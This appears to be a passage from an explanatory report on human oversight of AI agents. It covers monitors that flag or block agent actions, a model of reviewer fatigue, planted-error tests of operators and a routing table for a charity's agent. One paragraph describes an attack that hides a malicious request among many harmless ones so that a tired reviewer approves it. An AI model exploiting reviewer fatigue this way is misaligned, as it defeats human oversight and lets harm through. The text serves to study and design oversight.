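People with this prompt scored 81.7% on comprehension, compared with 57.1% for people with a conventional one. They also found the work more demanding, with a workload score of 43.0 compared with 27.3. The statement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests, the same number as with only a full log.

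The statements in this experiment were always correct, but a real product would need software to generate them. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed 7 and reported 6 as unknown. They say a further study should check whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

When the monitor could block actions itself, one agent's unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs containing an attack. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the software block clear violations and asking a person about unknown cases. If the monitor performed as well in daily use, the manager would see few prompts, and most would need human judgement.

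### When more questions let more harm through

Sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe if the person gets tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C requests and then gets worse. The chance of catching a harmful action at request number ℓ is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one falls to 60% at the 45th request and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

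Suppose the charity's agent proposes 100 actions in a day, ten of them harmful. The auditor sends the actions that look riskiest to the manager and lets the rest run. The harmful actions are spread evenly through the manager's queue. The values in the second column below are invented.

| Actions sent to the manager | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions that go ahead |
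| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 8 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 9 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Going from 10 requests to 25 helps because the manager sees three more harmful actions while still fresh. Beyond 25, most of the added requests are harmless, and they delay harmful ones until the manager is tired.

The order of the queue therefore matters a lot. If the manager could read all 100 requests with the riskiest first, the same formula predicts that the manager would stop about nine of the ten harmful actions. This ordering is possible when the manager reviews a finished batch, but not when the agent waits for an answer to each request.

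Turan applied the formula to 125 test actions that a combination of fixed rules and a language model had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Turan chose hard cases, and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, so 64% isn't a sensible target for ordinary work.

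An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions gave this attack a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack had no chance of success until about 100 harmless actions.

This result comes from a model rather than a human experiment, and Turan acknowledges that it follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which supports that assumption, but they also approved most of the early ones, so it is unrealistic to assume that reviewers start out perfect. The model's reviewer also never recovers, so 50 requests in a week have the same effect as 50 in an hour. The charity would have to measure its own manager's capacity.

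### Planting errors to test the operator

One way to measure an operator's attention is to plant errors and count how many they catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose that organisations similarly plant known errors in an agent's output. An operator who missed one might get a break, a different task or more training. The paper reports no trial of this.

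Anthropic's experiment, which planted one dangerous command in each session, shows that planted errors can reveal how poorly people check. It does not show whether regular tests would make them check better.

The charity's software could add an invented pair of donors, with the same name but different dates of birth, to a list of duplicates. For this to work:

- The software must discard the invented pair whatever the manager answers, and then reveal that it was a test.
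- The planted errors must resemble the agent's real ones. A manager who spots an absurd pair may still miss a father and son.
- The manager must see enough of them. If the manager catches 14 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

A good router makes the last condition hard to meet because it sends the manager few prompts. If the manager gets two prompts a week and one in ten is a test, it takes about two years to collect 20 results. The charity could instead plant errors among the routine edits that the manager spot-checks. Planting two a week would give 20 results in ten weeks.

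The tests may also change the behaviour they measure. A manager who expects one request in ten to be a test has good reason to read carefully, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without tests. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the results in performance reviews, and that a measure can stop being useful once people work towards it.

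The software could test whether the manager knows the mode by occasionally asking what would happen if the agent tried to email a donor now, and correcting a wrong answer immediately. Planted errors don't test this, because they only check whether the manager reads requests.

### A routing table for the charity

The table combines these remedies for the charity's four actions and adds a change of mode as a fifth. Entries marked E have some support from an experiment, often in a different setting, and those marked J are judgements.

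| Action | Mode | Who may change the mode | What the manager sees | What the software logs |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Reads the donor files | Autonomous (J) | The manager or the software, to a stricter mode (J) | A list of opened files, on request (J) | Each file, and where the agent later copies its contents (E) |
| Edits the summary document | Audited (E) | The software, to supervised mode; the manager, to any mode (J) | The changes at set checkpoints (E), riskiest first (J) | Each edit, the earlier version and the auditor's decision (J) |
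| Emails the donors | Supervised (J) | Only the manager, through a separate question (J) | The text, the recipients and the consequence of sending (E) | The exact text, who approved it and when (J) |
| Deletes duplicate records | Supervised (J) | Nobody until the task ends (J) | Notice ten minutes ahead (E), then the consequence (E) with each pair side by side (J) | The pairs, the answers, the backup and any planted pair the manager missed (J) |
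| Changes the mode | Autonomous if stricter, supervised if looser (J) | Nobody during the task (J) | An alert that doesn't rely on watching the screen (E), with a sentence on what will now run without approval (J) | The old and new modes, the time and who or what made the change (J) |

Some E entries have stronger evidence than others. Tracking copied contents is well supported. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 48 when it no longer tracked which files came from which. The case for auditing edits comes mainly from Anthropic's comparison of its auditor with human testers, which used dangerous shell commands. An auditor may be worse at judging a summary of donations. The ten-minute notice has the weakest support, because Lu and colleagues' drivers had seconds to respond and were looking at a tablet in the same car,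 while the operator here may be in a meeting down the hall.

Every entry about who may change the mode is a judgement, but these rules would at least keep the manager from learning from a donor that a colleague had moved emails to audited mode. The colleague's change would need the manager's consent, and an alert would go out when it took effect.

The table also works only if the software recognises each action correctly. Yan built a classifier that reads a tool's description and sorts it by the tool's possible consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation that banned one category at a time, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Asking a person whenever the classifier was unsure reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools that were stopped or queried unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. An office agent with a dozen tools doesn't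 need such a classifier, because the manager and whoever set up the software can label the tools by hand.
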